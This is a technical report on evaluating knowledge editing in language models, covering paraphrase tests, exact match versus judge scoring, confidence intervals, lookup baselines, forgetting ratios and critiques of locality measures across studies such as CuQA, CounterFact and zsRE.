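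Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 QAEdit edits to the same model, one after another. In the question-answering test, the average score on the edited wording fell to about 9%. FT-M scored 40.5%, while the other methods averaged about 3%. Scores were again much higher in the editing test. On paraphrases with Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE scored 73.2% in the editing test and 17.3% in the question-answering test.

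Free writing doesn't always lower the scores this much. Jeong and colleagues applied 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct and compared teacher forcing on all of them with exact match on a sample of 500. On paraphrases, LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method that trains on all the edits in mixed batches, scored 55.8% under teacher forcing and 53.0% on exact match. AlphaEdit dropped from 59.4% to 52.2%. The smaller losses may be due to CounterFact's short answers and to cutting each reply at the first full stop or line break.

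### Faults of the stricter rules

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that exact match marks a correct answer wrong if it uses a synonym or different formatting. For example, "the US" fails against "United States". Cleaning up replies before scoring can also cause errors. A program that cuts replies at the first full stop would reduce "J. R. R. Tolkien" to "J".

A list of accepted aliases for each answer keeps many correct replies from being marked wrong. The developer should compile the list before seeing the replies, because afterwards they may be tempted to add only the forms that a favoured method produces.

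Judges can recognise aliases and full sentences without such a list. Yang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human ratings better than exact match did. However, two judges can apply different standards. The judge in *The Mirage of Model Editing* rejects repeated answers. The instructions in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), written for scoring unedited models, tell the judge to accept a correct answer anywhere in the text and to assess only the requested fact. A reply that repeats "Tomas Ruiz" ten times would fail under the first set of instructions and probably pass under the second.

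*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* scores answers from 0 to 5 rather than pass or fail. Its judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, must write a short reason before scoring and choose the lower score when unsure. On questions that need two facts, a reply that gets the first fact right and then goes off topic can receive a 3. An average of 60% could come from many half-right answers or from a mix of perfect and useless ones, so it is not comparable with 60% exact match.

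Judges also make mistakes. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* warns that a judge can be biased when it compares a long reply with a very short reference answer, and most editing datasets have reference answers of fewer than five tokens. When a fact has been updated, the judge may itself have learned the old answer. If it learned that Anna Berg runs X, it might mark the new answer, "Tomas Ruiz", as wrong. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* instructs its judge to use only the supplied records, which should reduce this problem.

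Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of $p$ will then get a measured accuracy of

$$0.95p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.$$

If the judge misgrades 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, a true accuracy of 85% becomes 81.5%, and a true 10% becomes 14%. Such errors shrink all differences between methods by a tenth, which does little harm. A judge that is more lenient towards long replies or a certain style does more harm, because it inflates the scores of methods that produce them. A developer can check for this by grading a random sample of replies from each method by hand and comparing the judge's error rates across methods.

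### What editing papers use now

Editing papers from 2026 don't share a protocol, but several use the rules introduced with CounterFact. *Spectral Characterization* and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) both compare the probabilities of the new and old answers. Gu and colleagues also report what they call the standard editing metrics, as do Liu, Gao and Wu (2026) in *MetaKE*. *Spectral Characterization* acknowledges that recent work has questioned such tests, but leaves newer measures to later research.

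Jeong and colleagues report token scores under teacher forcing as their main results. They cite Yang and colleagues' warning that this method can overestimate success, and they add the exact-match test on 500 cases in an appendix.

Other papers score what the model writes. Ren and colleagues allow up to 50 tokens for an ordinary chat model and 1,024 for a model that reasons first. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* treats free writing as a core measure. *CRANE* counts an edit as successful only if the final answer is right and a judge confirms that the written reasoning relies on the edited fact. This is the strictest of these rules, but it works only for models that write out their reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached the answer.

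A paraphrase score of 90% in a 2026 paper can mean that the model wrote the new answer, that it predicted most of the answer's tokens when given the correct preceding ones, or only that it assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Papers usually call the measure "generalisation" in all three cases.

### Combining several paraphrases

If each fact has more than one paraphrase, the scorer has to combine the results. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, averages over the paraphrases of each fact and then over the facts. This differs from averaging over all questions when some facts have more paraphrases than others. If a model answers all nine paraphrases of one fact correctly and fails the only paraphrase of another, it scores 90% averaged over questions but 50% averaged over facts. Averaging by fact is usually better, because the number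 of paraphrases a fact has is unrelated to its importance.

An average also hides how the errors are spread. Take 200 facts with five paraphrases each, and a model that answers 850 of the 1,000 questions correctly, or 85%. The share of facts it answers correctly in every wording could be anything from 25% to 85%:

- If the 150 errors all fall on different facts, only 50 facts (25%) have no error.
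- If the errors are independent of each other, the expected share is $0.85^5 = 0.44$, or about 89 facts.
- If the errors fall on 30 facts that the model gets wrong in every wording, the other 170 facts (85%) have no error.

These cases call for different remedies. In the last case, 30 updates failed completely, and the developer could simply repeat them. In the first, the model answered most wordings correctly for every updated fact, but it failed on at least one wording for 150 facts.

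Average accuracy across the paraphrases estimates how often a user who asks once, in one of these wordings, will get the right answer. The share of facts that the model answers correctly in every wording is a better measure of whether it has learned a fact reliably, but this share depends on the number of paraphrases. If errors were independent and average accuracy were 85%, the share would be 72% with two paraphrases and 20% with ten. Studies that report it therefore need to state how many paraphrases they used. A single faulty paraphrase can also make a well-learned fact count as a failure.

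### Sampling error

A test covers only some of the facts a developer cares about, so its score has a margin of error. The usual formula for 850 correct answers out of 1,000 gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1000}} = 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points either way. This is too small, because it treats the 1,000 answers as independent observations. Paraphrases of one fact share the same update, the same subject and the same reference answer. If the update failed to take effect, the model will probably get all five wrong. If the reference answer is misspelt, exact match will reject all five. After seeing four failures, a developer learns little from the fifth.

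The remedy is to give each fact a single score, the share of its paraphrases answered correctly, and to calculate the margin from those. Suppose the 200 facts came out like this:

| Paraphrases correct, out of five | Number of facts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 145 |
| 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 0 | 5 |

The mean of the fact scores $s_i$ is again 85%, and their standard deviation is 0.283. With $N = 200$ facts, the 95% confidence interval is

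$$\bar{s} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(s_i)}{\sqrt{N}} = 0.85 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.283}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.85 \pm 0.039.$$

The confidence interval runs from about 81% to 89%, nearly twice as wide as the interval from the usual formula. The 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 320 independent ones would. The share of facts correct in every wording is 72.5%, with a margin of error of 6.2 points.

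The correlation between the results for two paraphrases of a fact is about 0.53 in this invented example, which published results suggest is realistic. Gu and colleagues print a "±" value after each score, and these values match the standard deviation of per-fact results on a scale from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 63.95 ± 0.43 on CounterFact's paraphrases, of which there are normally two per fact. The standard deviation would be 0.34 if the two results for a fact were independent and 0.48 if they always agreed, so 0.43 implies a correlation of about 0.6. The same calculation gives between 0.4 and 0.6 for nine of the twelve CounterFact results.

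Readers who mistake these "±" values for margins of error will overestimate the precision of the scores. The score on the edited wording in the same row is 80.70 ± 0.39, but with 1,000 edits, its 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points.

When paraphrases are this strongly correlated, adding more of them barely narrows the interval. In the invented example, even an unlimited number of paraphrases per fact would reduce the margin from 3.9 points to 3.6, while doubling the number of facts would reduce it to 2.8. A few paraphrases per fact are still necessary to see how the errors are spread, but beyond that a developer with a fixed budget gains more by adding facts.

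Facts can depend on each other too. For example, one bad zsRE template can cause errors in hundreds of facts. If the test covers enough relations, a developer can allow for this with a bootstrap over relations. The bootstrap repeatedly draws whole relations at random with replacement, recalculates the score each time, and uses the spread of the scores as the margin of error. None of these intervals include the variation between training runs, which is why Liu and colleagues average their main results over three random seeds.

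The best way to compare two methods is to test both on the same facts and calculate the difference in score for each fact. Suppose one method scores 85% and another 82% on the same 200 facts, so that their separate confidence intervals overlap widely. If both methods tend to fail on the same facts, the differences may have a standard deviation of only 0.15. The margin of error for the average difference is then 2.1 points, so the 3-point lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of facts.

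## Judging whether the update was learned

De Cao and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from Google, to mark claims as true or false without consulting any evidence. They then edited the model, with each edit meant to reverse its verdict on one claim. Fine-tuning only the first layer reversed the verdict on 100% of the edited claims but on only 42.24% of their paraphrases.

De Cao and colleagues kept only the paraphrases that got the same verdict as the original claim before the edit, so the score started at 0%. The score of 42% after the edit is therefore a rise from 0% rather than a sign of guessing between the two possible verdicts. About 58% of the paraphrases still got the old verdict.

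De Cao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overfits to specific inputs. Their stopping rule may also have contributed to the failures on paraphrases, since they stopped training on a claim as soon as its verdict changed. For example, an edit might raise the probability of "true" from 10% to 51% for the edited claim and from 10% to 45% for a paraphrase. The paraphrase would count as a failure even though its probability rose almost as much. More training would help in that case, whereas overfitting calls for more varied wordings. A developer can distinguish the two by checking the paraphrases' probabilities as well as their verdicts.

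### Adding paraphrases to the training

De Cao and colleagues also edited a model that answers zsRE questions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited model gave the new verdict or answer.

| Method | Edited claims | Reworded claims | Edited questions | Generated paraphrases | Human paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100.0 | 42.24 | 98.68 | 89.86 | 93.59 |
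| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 95.58 | 100.0 | 97.77 | 98.84 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.80 | 82.69 | 94.65 | 86.50 | 92.06 |
| KnowledgeEditor, paraphrases in training | 98.50 | 95.25 | 94.12 | 91.20 | 94.53 |

Fine-tuning all layers had the best paraphrase scores here, but it also changed about a third of the answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning the first layer did far better on questions than on claims, possibly because the new answers to the questions were the model's own lower-ranked guesses. A small change to the weights may be enough to make such a guess the top answer for several wordings at once.

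The last row shows the effect of adding paraphrases when training KnowledgeEditor. This version of the editor network was also trained to make the edited model give the new answer to rewordings of each sample question. In the test it received only one wording of each new edit, so it couldn't have memorised the test paraphrases.

This training raised the score on generated paraphrases from 86.50% to 91.20% and on human ones from 92.06% to 94.53%. It removed 35% of the errors on generated paraphrases and 31% of those on human ones. De Cao and colleagues made the training paraphrases mainly by back-translation. The similar improvement on human paraphrases suggests that KnowledgeEditor learned something more general than the quirks of the translation system.

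With this training, the score on human paraphrases (94.53%) is slightly higher than the score on the edited questions themselves (94.12%). Only about 30% of the data has human paraphrases, so the two scores cover different sets of facts, and the difference doesn't mean that the rewordings were easier for the model.

### Reading the two scores together

A comparison of $\mathcal{K}_t$ and $\mathcal{P}_t$ is most informative when both scores cover the same facts. Each fact then has one of four outcomes:

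| Training question | Paraphrase | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model learned the fact, or knew it before |
| Right | Wrong | The answer depends on the wording, or the paraphrase is faulty |
| Wrong | Right | Chance, or a fault in the training question or the scoring |
| Wrong | Wrong | The update did not take effect, or a later one overwrote it |

Papers usually report only the two totals, but these still limit how common each outcome can be. Let $a$ be the accuracy on the training questions and $p$ the accuracy on the paraphrases, with $a \ge p$. The share of facts that the model gets right only in the training wording is then between $a - p$ and $1 - p$. For fine-tuning in CuQA, where $a$ is 92.6% and $p$ is 85.9%, this share would be between 6.7% and 14.1% if both scores covered the same facts.

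A low paraphrase score doesn't always mean that the model generalises badly. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1,000 zsRE edits. One, which editing studies had usually used, trains on a single edit until the model learns it and then moves on to the next. The other, which is standard outside model editing, makes repeated passes through all the edits.

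| Order of training | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit at a time | 75.3% | 67.2% | 8.1 points |
| Repeated passes | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 points |

The paraphrase score rose by almost 25 points while the gap hardly changed. When the model was trained on one edit at a time, later edits overwrote earlier ones, so it failed on both wordings. A developer who looked only at the 67.2% might have tried to raise it by training on more varied wordings, although the main problem was the order of training.

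A score near 100% on the training questions is of little help in judging whether the model learned the update. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 in 160 places, one at a time, and got almost perfect scores on the edited questions in nearly all of them. The paraphrase scores varied much more and were highest for some of the early layers.

LocFT-BF, the method that came out of this work, scored about 99% on edited questions from zsRE after 3,000 edits to each of three models. On paraphrases, it scored 75.8% with Llama 3, 74.4% with Qwen2.5 and 49.6% with Mistral. After 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, it scored 99.80% on edited questions and 57.60% on paraphrases. If both scores cover the same facts, the model gave the new answer for about 42% of them only when the question used the training wording. The models generated their answers freely, so teacher forcing did not inflate the scores.

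Larger models did not do better. After 1,000 edits, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 83.4% on paraphrases, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored below 70%. Yang and colleagues had searched only the smaller model for the best layer to edit, which may explain part of the difference.

### How the CuQA methods compare

Lee and colleagues compared six ways of teaching T5 the target facts. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters. RecAdam does the same but adds a penalty $\mathcal{R}$ for moving away from the old parameters:

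$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{FT} + (1-\lambda(t))\,\mathcal{R},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss and $\lambda(t)$ rises from near 0 to near 1 during training. The penalty therefore matters most at the start.

K-adapter adds an extra transformer layer. The original version trains only the added parts, but Lee and colleagues also train the decoder, so 538 million of the 840 million parameters can change. LoRA changes only 62 million. The last two systems, which are Lee and colleagues' own, combine K-adapter or LoRA with a selector that switches on the added module only for questions that resemble the target questions.

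The table gives the percentage of exact matches. The "share of gain" is the improvement on $\mathcal{P}_t$ divided by the largest possible improvement. For fine-tuning on zsRE, the score rose from 28.5% to 85.9%, which is 57.4 of a possible 71.5 points, or about 80%.

| Method | zsRE $\mathcal{K}_t$ | zsRE $\mathcal{P}_t$ | Share of gain | SituatedQA $\mathcal{K}_t$ | SituatedQA $\mathcal{P}_t$ | Share of gain |
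|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 25.7 | 28.5 | – | 35.3 | 33.7 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 92.6 | 85.9 | 80% | 94.9 | 92.9 | 89% |
| RecAdam | 91.6 | 83.5 | 77% | 93.8 | 92.1 | 88% |
| K-adapter | 96.4 | 89.6 | 85% | 94.8 | 89.4 | 84% |
| LoRA | 92.9 | 84.8 | 79% | 94.0 | 90.5 | 86% |
| Selector with K-adapter | 96.4 | 91.1 | 88% | 94.9 | 90.3 | 85% |
| Selector with LoRA | 95.3 | 89.4 | 85% | 95.1 | 90.0 | 85% |

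All six methods learned most of the target facts well enough to answer a reworded question. On zsRE, the selector with K-adapter has the highest paraphrase score and the smallest gap between the two wordings (5.3 points). RecAdam and LoRA have the largest gap (8.1 points).

Lee and colleagues write that K-adapter performs poorly on paraphrases and generalises badly. This fits the SituatedQA results, where K-adapter has the lowest paraphrase score and the largest gap, but not the zsRE results. On zsRE, K-adapter scores 89.6% on $\mathcal{P}_t$, the highest of the four methods without a selector and 3.7 points above fine-tuning. Its gap of 6.8 points is almost the same as fine-tuning's 6.7.

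The methods also rank differently on the two datasets. Fine-tuning has the highest paraphrase score on SituatedQA, ahead of both systems with a selector. This result is less certain than those on zsRE because SituatedQA has only 1,600 target paraphrases, made by back-translation, but it is still a reason not to choose a method from the zsRE scores alone.

The location of the added parameters can matter more than the choice between these methods. Lee and colleagues tried LoRA with their selector in different parts of T5. It scored between 59.6% and 65.5% on $\mathcal{P}_t$ in the attention layers, depending on the size of the matrices, and between 87.1% and 90.0% in the feed-forward layers. They conclude that feed-forward layers are more relevant for memorising facts. But they give no scores on $\mathcal{K}_t$, so it isn't clear whether the attention version failed to generalise or failed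 to learn the training questions.

### What a plain lookup would score

The selector compares questions as vectors, which it gets by averaging the internal states of T5's encoder, the part that reads the question. The added module sits only in the decoder, which writes the answers, so the update doesn't alter the vectors.

Based on Lee and colleagues' figures, a lookup that skips the module and returns the answer stored with the closest question would score about 93.9% on $\mathcal{P}_t$, compared with 91.1% for the best trained system in the comparison. The 93.9% score includes 854 paraphrases for which the selector found no match, all counted as failures. The original model answered 35.1% of those correctly, so a lookup that passed them to the original model would score about 95.2%.

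A model can score high on $\mathcal{P}_t$ by attaching the new answer to a group of similar questions and looking it up by similarity, without connecting the new fact to anything else it has learned. This differs from both memorising a string and changing the fact.

None of this shows that a fine-tuned model works like a lookup. When the selector in Lee and colleagues' system wrongly matched paraphrases about source facts to target questions, the system with the trained module still answered 70.8% of them correctly, whereas a lookup always fails on these. On the target paraphrases that the selector matched, however, the trained system scored 91.7% and the lookup 97.4%, so the lookup would look better on $\mathcal{P}_t$ alone.

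The CuQA figures show that an external memory can also score very well on paraphrases, which weakens a common argument in editing papers. *ManiEdit* (2026), for example, presents its method's high paraphrase scores as evidence of "genuine knowledge internalization", in contrast to methods that rely on an external memory.

### Other experiments with lookups

CuQA is not an isolated case. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, included a lookup among their baselines for editing T5. It stored a vector for each edited question and returned the stored answer if a new question was close enough. Otherwise the original model answered. With ten edits at a time, the exact-match scores on zsRE were:

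| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.2% |
| MEND | 82.3% |
| Lookup | 94.4% |
| SERAC | 98.6% |

SERAC, the only method to beat the lookup, also keeps its edits in an external memory. The lookup's score fell to 51.5% on a harder set that added true-or-false questions and questions about what follows from an edit, but it would have seemed an excellent way to update a model if the test had used only simple rewordings.

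The lookup had only ten stored questions to tell apart. A lookup would do about as well with the 60,000 in CuQA, so the method also works in larger tests.

Ordinary closed-book question answering has the same problem. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets and found that 28% to 34% had a paraphrase in the training data. In a sample of 100 of these pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

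Lewis and colleagues then compared trained models with a lookup that returned the answer to the most similar training question. These are the scores on test questions with a paraphrase in the training data:

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup by shared words | 56.8% | 68.8% | 63.9% |
| Lookup by question vectors | 69.4% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| BART, closed-book | 67.6% | 67.3% | 71.5% |
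| T5 with 11 billion parameters, closed-book | 77.2% | – | 82.1% |

The lookup by question vectors beat BART on all three datasets. The much larger T5 beat the lookup on the two datasets where Lewis and colleagues had results for it, although it had trained on about 10% more questions. So a trained model can do better than a lookup on paraphrases.

Some lookups fail a paraphrase test. In *CRANE*'s tests of a model that takes images, GRACE scored 91.2% on the wording used for the edit, but 0.2% on reworded questions and 0.3% with another photograph of the same thing. GRACE matches questions much more strictly than Lee and colleagues' selector.

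### Lookups built into the model

Some recent language models have a kind of lookup built in. DeepSeek's Engram architecture, for example, stores a learned vector for each of many short token sequences. Whenever one of these sequences occurs in the input, the model retrieves its vector and uses it in the rest of the computation. A developer can update a fact by changing the vectors for sequences that occur in questions about it.

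In such a model, success on a paraphrase can depend directly on shared word sequences. *User as Engram* (2026) reports a small test of four facts with five paraphrases each. After the researchers wrote each fact into the memory under one wording, the model ranked the right answer first for 10 of the 20 paraphrases. The successful paraphrases tended to end in the same tokens as the trained wording. Writing each fact under all five paraphrases raised the score to 100%, but this no longer tested generalisation because the model had been trained on those wordings.

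Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, tested the approach on a larger scale, with 2,000 edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a similar memory. Before each edit, the model itself wrote four other wordings of the request. Their method then changed the vectors for sequences of two to four tokens ending at the subject's name, in the original wording and in the four new ones. The scores on held-out paraphrases were:

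| | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| EngramEdit, one wording | 75.0% | 83.4% |
| EngramEdit, four extra wordings | 97.0% | 93.7% |
| MoEEdit, one wording | 67.1% | 78.7% |
| MoEEdit, four extra wordings | 59.8% | 72.9% |

On CounterFact, a paraphrase passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a score of 97.0% doesn't mean the model would write the new answer that often. Adding paraphrases to the training helped EngramEdit but harmed MoEEdit, which edits the model's ordinary weights, so it doesn't reliably help every method.

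Cai and colleagues also checked which CounterFact paraphrases reached a changed vector for the right fact. About 98% did, and between 97% and 99% of those succeeded. The other 78 paraphrases contained none of the relevant sequences. They made up 1.95% of the test but about half of all failures, so roughly 70 of the 78 failed. The same edits would probably have scored much lower on a test with more unusual wordings.

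An experiment on the memory itself gave causal evidence of where the answers came from, which a paraphrase score can't provide. Cai and colleagues took 5,850 questions that the edited model had passed and, for each one, switched off the changes for the fact in question, fewer than five vectors on average. The model then failed 5,228 of the questions. Switching off the same number of changes for other facts caused no failures.

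A lookup inside a model can do more than return a stored answer. When the edited model reasoned step by step, it correctly answered 36.9% of questions that combine two facts, compared with 12.6% for the best other method. The retrieved vectors feed into the model's later computation, which entries in an external list of questions and answers can't do. The model still failed most of these questions, despite its very high paraphrase score.

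### Using a lookup as a control

Anyone who reports a paraphrase score should report the score of a lookup on the same test. It needs no training, and it shows how much of the score similarity to the training questions could explain. A developer can run it in four steps:

1. Store every question and answer used in the update, including any extra wordings that a person or program generated for training.
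2. For each held-out paraphrase, find the most similar stored question and return its answer. The similarity measure should come from the unedited model or another model that has not seen the update.
3. Score these answers by the same rule as the updated model's answers.
4. Compare the updated model's accuracy on the paraphrases that the lookup gets right with its accuracy on those it gets wrong.

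Repeating this with a lookup that only counts shared words is worthwhile, because a high score would show that the paraphrases are too close to the training questions. A high score from a lookup based on a language model's vectors is harder to interpret, because the vectors already capture some of the questions' meaning. It shows that recognising similar questions is enough to pass the test, even if the wording has changed a good deal.

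If the lookup scores 40% and the updated model scores 90%, similarity to the stored questions can't explain most of the model's correct answers. If both score about 90%, the paraphrase test can't show whether the model learned the new fact or only learned to give the new answer to similar questions.

The comparison in the fourth step can be useful even when the lookup does very well. In CuQA, the lookup would have failed on about 1,460 of the 24,000 target paraphrases, which is enough to measure the updated model's accuracy on them to within about 2.6 percentage points. If the model did no better on these paraphrases than before the update, its high overall score would be weak evidence of anything more than lookup by similarity. If it did much better, it must have used something the lookup lacks.

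Some of the paraphrases on which a lookup fails will be faulty, because a rewording that loses the original question's meaning is also likely to be far from that question. A developer should therefore read a sample of these paraphrases before treating the updated model's errors on them as evidence that it has not learned the facts.

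## Judging what the update damaged

A model can forget who runs company Y while learning that Tomas Ruiz runs company X. Questions that test for such damage need held-out wordings too. A model that was trained on "Who is the chief executive of Y?" before the update may still answer that exact question correctly after the update has damaged its knowledge of Y. A developer who tests only that wording would then miss the damage, and a user who asks "Who runs Y?" would get a wrong answer.

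### Forgetting in CuQA

The table gives Lee and colleagues' exact-match percentages for CuQA's source facts, in the trained wording ($\mathcal{K}_s$) and in held-out paraphrases ($\mathcal{P}_s$). "NQ" stands for Natural Questions.

| Method | zsRE $\mathcal{K}_s$ | zsRE $\mathcal{P}_s$ | NQ $\mathcal{K}_s$ | NQ $\mathcal{P}_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 95.6 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 94.9 |
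| Fine-tuning | 76.7 | 70.6 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| RecAdam | 80.5 | 74.7 | 93.1 | 82.1 |
| K-adapter | 80.5 | 70.8 | 94.4 | 81.4 |
| LoRA | 71.1 | 62.9 | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Selector with K-adapter | 86.3 | 78.9 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| Selector with LoRA | 90.5 | 90.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

On NQ, fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 3.7 points on the trained wording, which many developers would accept, but by 12.4 points on the paraphrases. LoRA loses 6.8 points on the trained wording and 20.9 on the paraphrases, and K-adapter loses 2.2 and 13.5. For all three methods, testing only the trained wording would miss at least two thirds of the forgetting measured on the paraphrases.

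The old model got 94.9% of the paraphrases right, so they weren't simply harder questions. But Lee and colleagues may have kept only rewordings that the old model answered the same way as the original question. Some of those answers could have been right by a narrow margin, so almost any change to the weights would make them wrong. A user would still see this as forgetting, but counting those errors might overstate how much the update disturbed the model's firmer knowledge.

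Testing only with the trained wording understates the damage less on zsRE, where fine-tuning loses 18.9 points on $\mathcal{K}_s$ and 24.6 on $\mathcal{P}_s$. One possible reason is that the zsRE paraphrases use templates that also appeared in training with other subjects, whereas the NQ paraphrases come from back-translation.

The wording of the test questions also affects which method appears to do the least damage. K-adapter keeps more of the NQ source knowledge than fine-tuning when tested on the trained questions, but less when tested on the paraphrases. Lee and colleagues remark that K-adapter generalises poorly, and these results support that more strongly than the results on target knowledge do.

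The selector with LoRA does almost no damage on NQ, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and usually keeps the added module off for source questions. The selector with K-adapter loses 6.8 points on the NQ paraphrases. Its training also changes the decoder, so turning off the module probably doesn't restore the old model.

### Facts forgotten for each fact learned

The F/U ratio sets the source facts forgotten against the target facts learned. Let $N_s$ and $N_t$ be the numbers of source and target questions, $d_s$ the drop in accuracy on the source questions, and $g_t$ the gain on the target questions. Then

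$$\text{F/U} = \frac{d_s N_s}{g_t N_t}.$$

When fine-tuned on zsRE, the model forgot 11,340 old facts and learned 40,140 new ones, or about 0.28 forgotten for each one learned.

The ratio measures net losses, so any source answers that the update happens to correct offset some of the forgotten ones. This effect is small when the old model already gets nearly everything right. On NQ, where the old model started at 96.6% accuracy, fine-tuning made it forget between 3.7% and 7.1% of the source answers.

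A bigger problem is that the published ratio uses only the trained wordings. The same calculation is possible with the paraphrase accuracies, scaled up to the full sets of 59,000 source and 8,300 target questions. For fine-tuning on NQ it gives

$$\frac{0.124 \times 59{,}000}{0.592 \times 8{,}300} = \frac{7{,}316}{4{,}914} \approx 1.5,$$

compared with the published 0.435. On this measure the model forgets three facts for every two it learns. The table repeats the calculation for the other methods.

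| Method | zsRE, published | zsRE, from paraphrases | NQ, published | NQ, from paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.284 | 0.43 | 0.435 | 1.5 |
| RecAdam | 0.230 | 0.37 | 0.419 | 1.6 |
| K-adapter | 0.215 | 0.40 | 0.259 | 1.7 |
| LoRA | 0.366 | 0.57 | 0.800 | 2.6 |
| Selector with K-adapter | 0.132 | 0.26 | 0.118 | 0.85 |
| Selector with LoRA | 0.073 | 0.08 | 0.117 | About 0 |

The paraphrase figures are this report's calculations, not Lee and colleagues'. They are based on the assumption that the facts with paraphrases are representative of the rest, although only 54% of the NQ source facts and 19% of the target facts have a paraphrase. Sampling error alone gives the fine-tuning figure a range of about 1.4 to 1.6. If results differ for the facts without paraphrases, the error could be much larger.

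The sizes of the two sets also affect the ratio. NQ has about seven source questions for each target question, so a percentage point of forgetting counts about seven times as much as a point of learning. If the sets were the same size and the percentages were unchanged, the ratio for fine-tuning would be about 0.06 instead of the published 0.435. This is why fine-tuning has a higher published ratio on NQ than on zsRE, even though it lowers $\mathcal{K}_s$ by 3.7 points on NQ, compared with 18.9 on zsRE.

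Researchers choose how many source questions to ask, and the model knows far more than those questions cover. If Lee and colleagues had tested twice as many source facts of the same kind, the ratio would have doubled with no change in the model. A developer can use the ratio to compare methods on one dataset, but not to compare datasets or to estimate the total amount a model has forgotten.

The size of the update matters less, at least in theory. Lee and colleagues tested the three sizes of zsRE and describe the loss of source knowledge under fine-tuning and LoRA as proportional to the number of target facts. If that is exactly right, an update with a quarter as many facts does a quarter of the damage, so the damage per fact stays the same.

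### Several updates in a row

A deployed model would need many updates. Lee and colleagues trained on four batches of zsRE facts, one after another, and tracked accuracy on the source facts and on every earlier batch.

With fine-tuning, accuracy on the source facts fell throughout. With LoRA, the model forgot the earlier target batches faster than the source facts. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the number of parameters, since LoRA stores the target facts in small added matrices while the source facts remain in the much larger original network. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the two groups of facts also differ in how the model learned them.

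The selector with LoRA retained all five batches of facts best. It gives each batch its own module. When a question resembles one from the second batch, the system switches on only the first two modules, the ones active when the model learned that batch. Later modules can't interfere unless the selector matches the question to the wrong batch.

### Locality tests and their critics

Editing studies usually measure damage with questions about unrelated facts, a measure known as locality. Some compare the edited model's answers with those it gave before the edit, as De Cao and colleagues did. Others compare them with the dataset's reference answers. On CounterFact, many studies check only that the model still assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the new object from the edit.

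*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* argues that tests based on reference answers measure damage poorly. In the study, an unedited Llama 3 8B answered 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions, and GPT-5 nano judged the replies. Only about 33% agreed with the reference answers. For the other 67%, the test compares the edited model's reply with an answer the model did not give before the edit.

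Scoring under teacher forcing hardly distinguished the questions the unedited model had answered correctly from those it had not. The model scored 40.6% on the first group and 37.6% on the second, since it could often guess a token from the ones before it. Requiring the whole reference answer to match was no better, since the model then scored 0.5% even on the questions it had answered correctly. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) also notes that strict matching puts zsRE locality close to zero.

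The locality critique then tested whether the scores respond to damage. MEMIT has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how strongly it avoids disturbing other knowledge. The study made 2,000 edits at once with values of $\lambda$ from 150 to 1.5 million. It compared the usual scores with a measure that needs no reference answers, the overlap between the model's $k$ most probable next tokens before and after the edit:

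$$\text{overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta) \cap S_k(q,\theta')|}{k}.$$

Here $S_k(q,\theta)$ is the set of the $k$ most probable tokens right after question $q$. With $k=1$, the average is the share of questions for which the most probable token stayed the same.

| | CounterFact, usual score | CounterFact, same first choice | zsRE, usual score | zsRE, same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
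| $\lambda = 1{,}500{,}000$ | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| $\lambda = 15{,}000$ (common setting) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| $\lambda = 150$ | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

On CounterFact, the usual score moved by less than 3 points, while the model's first choice changed for up to a quarter of the prompts. On zsRE, the usual score rose after editing, even though the edits at the common setting changed the model's first choice on more than half of the unrelated questions.

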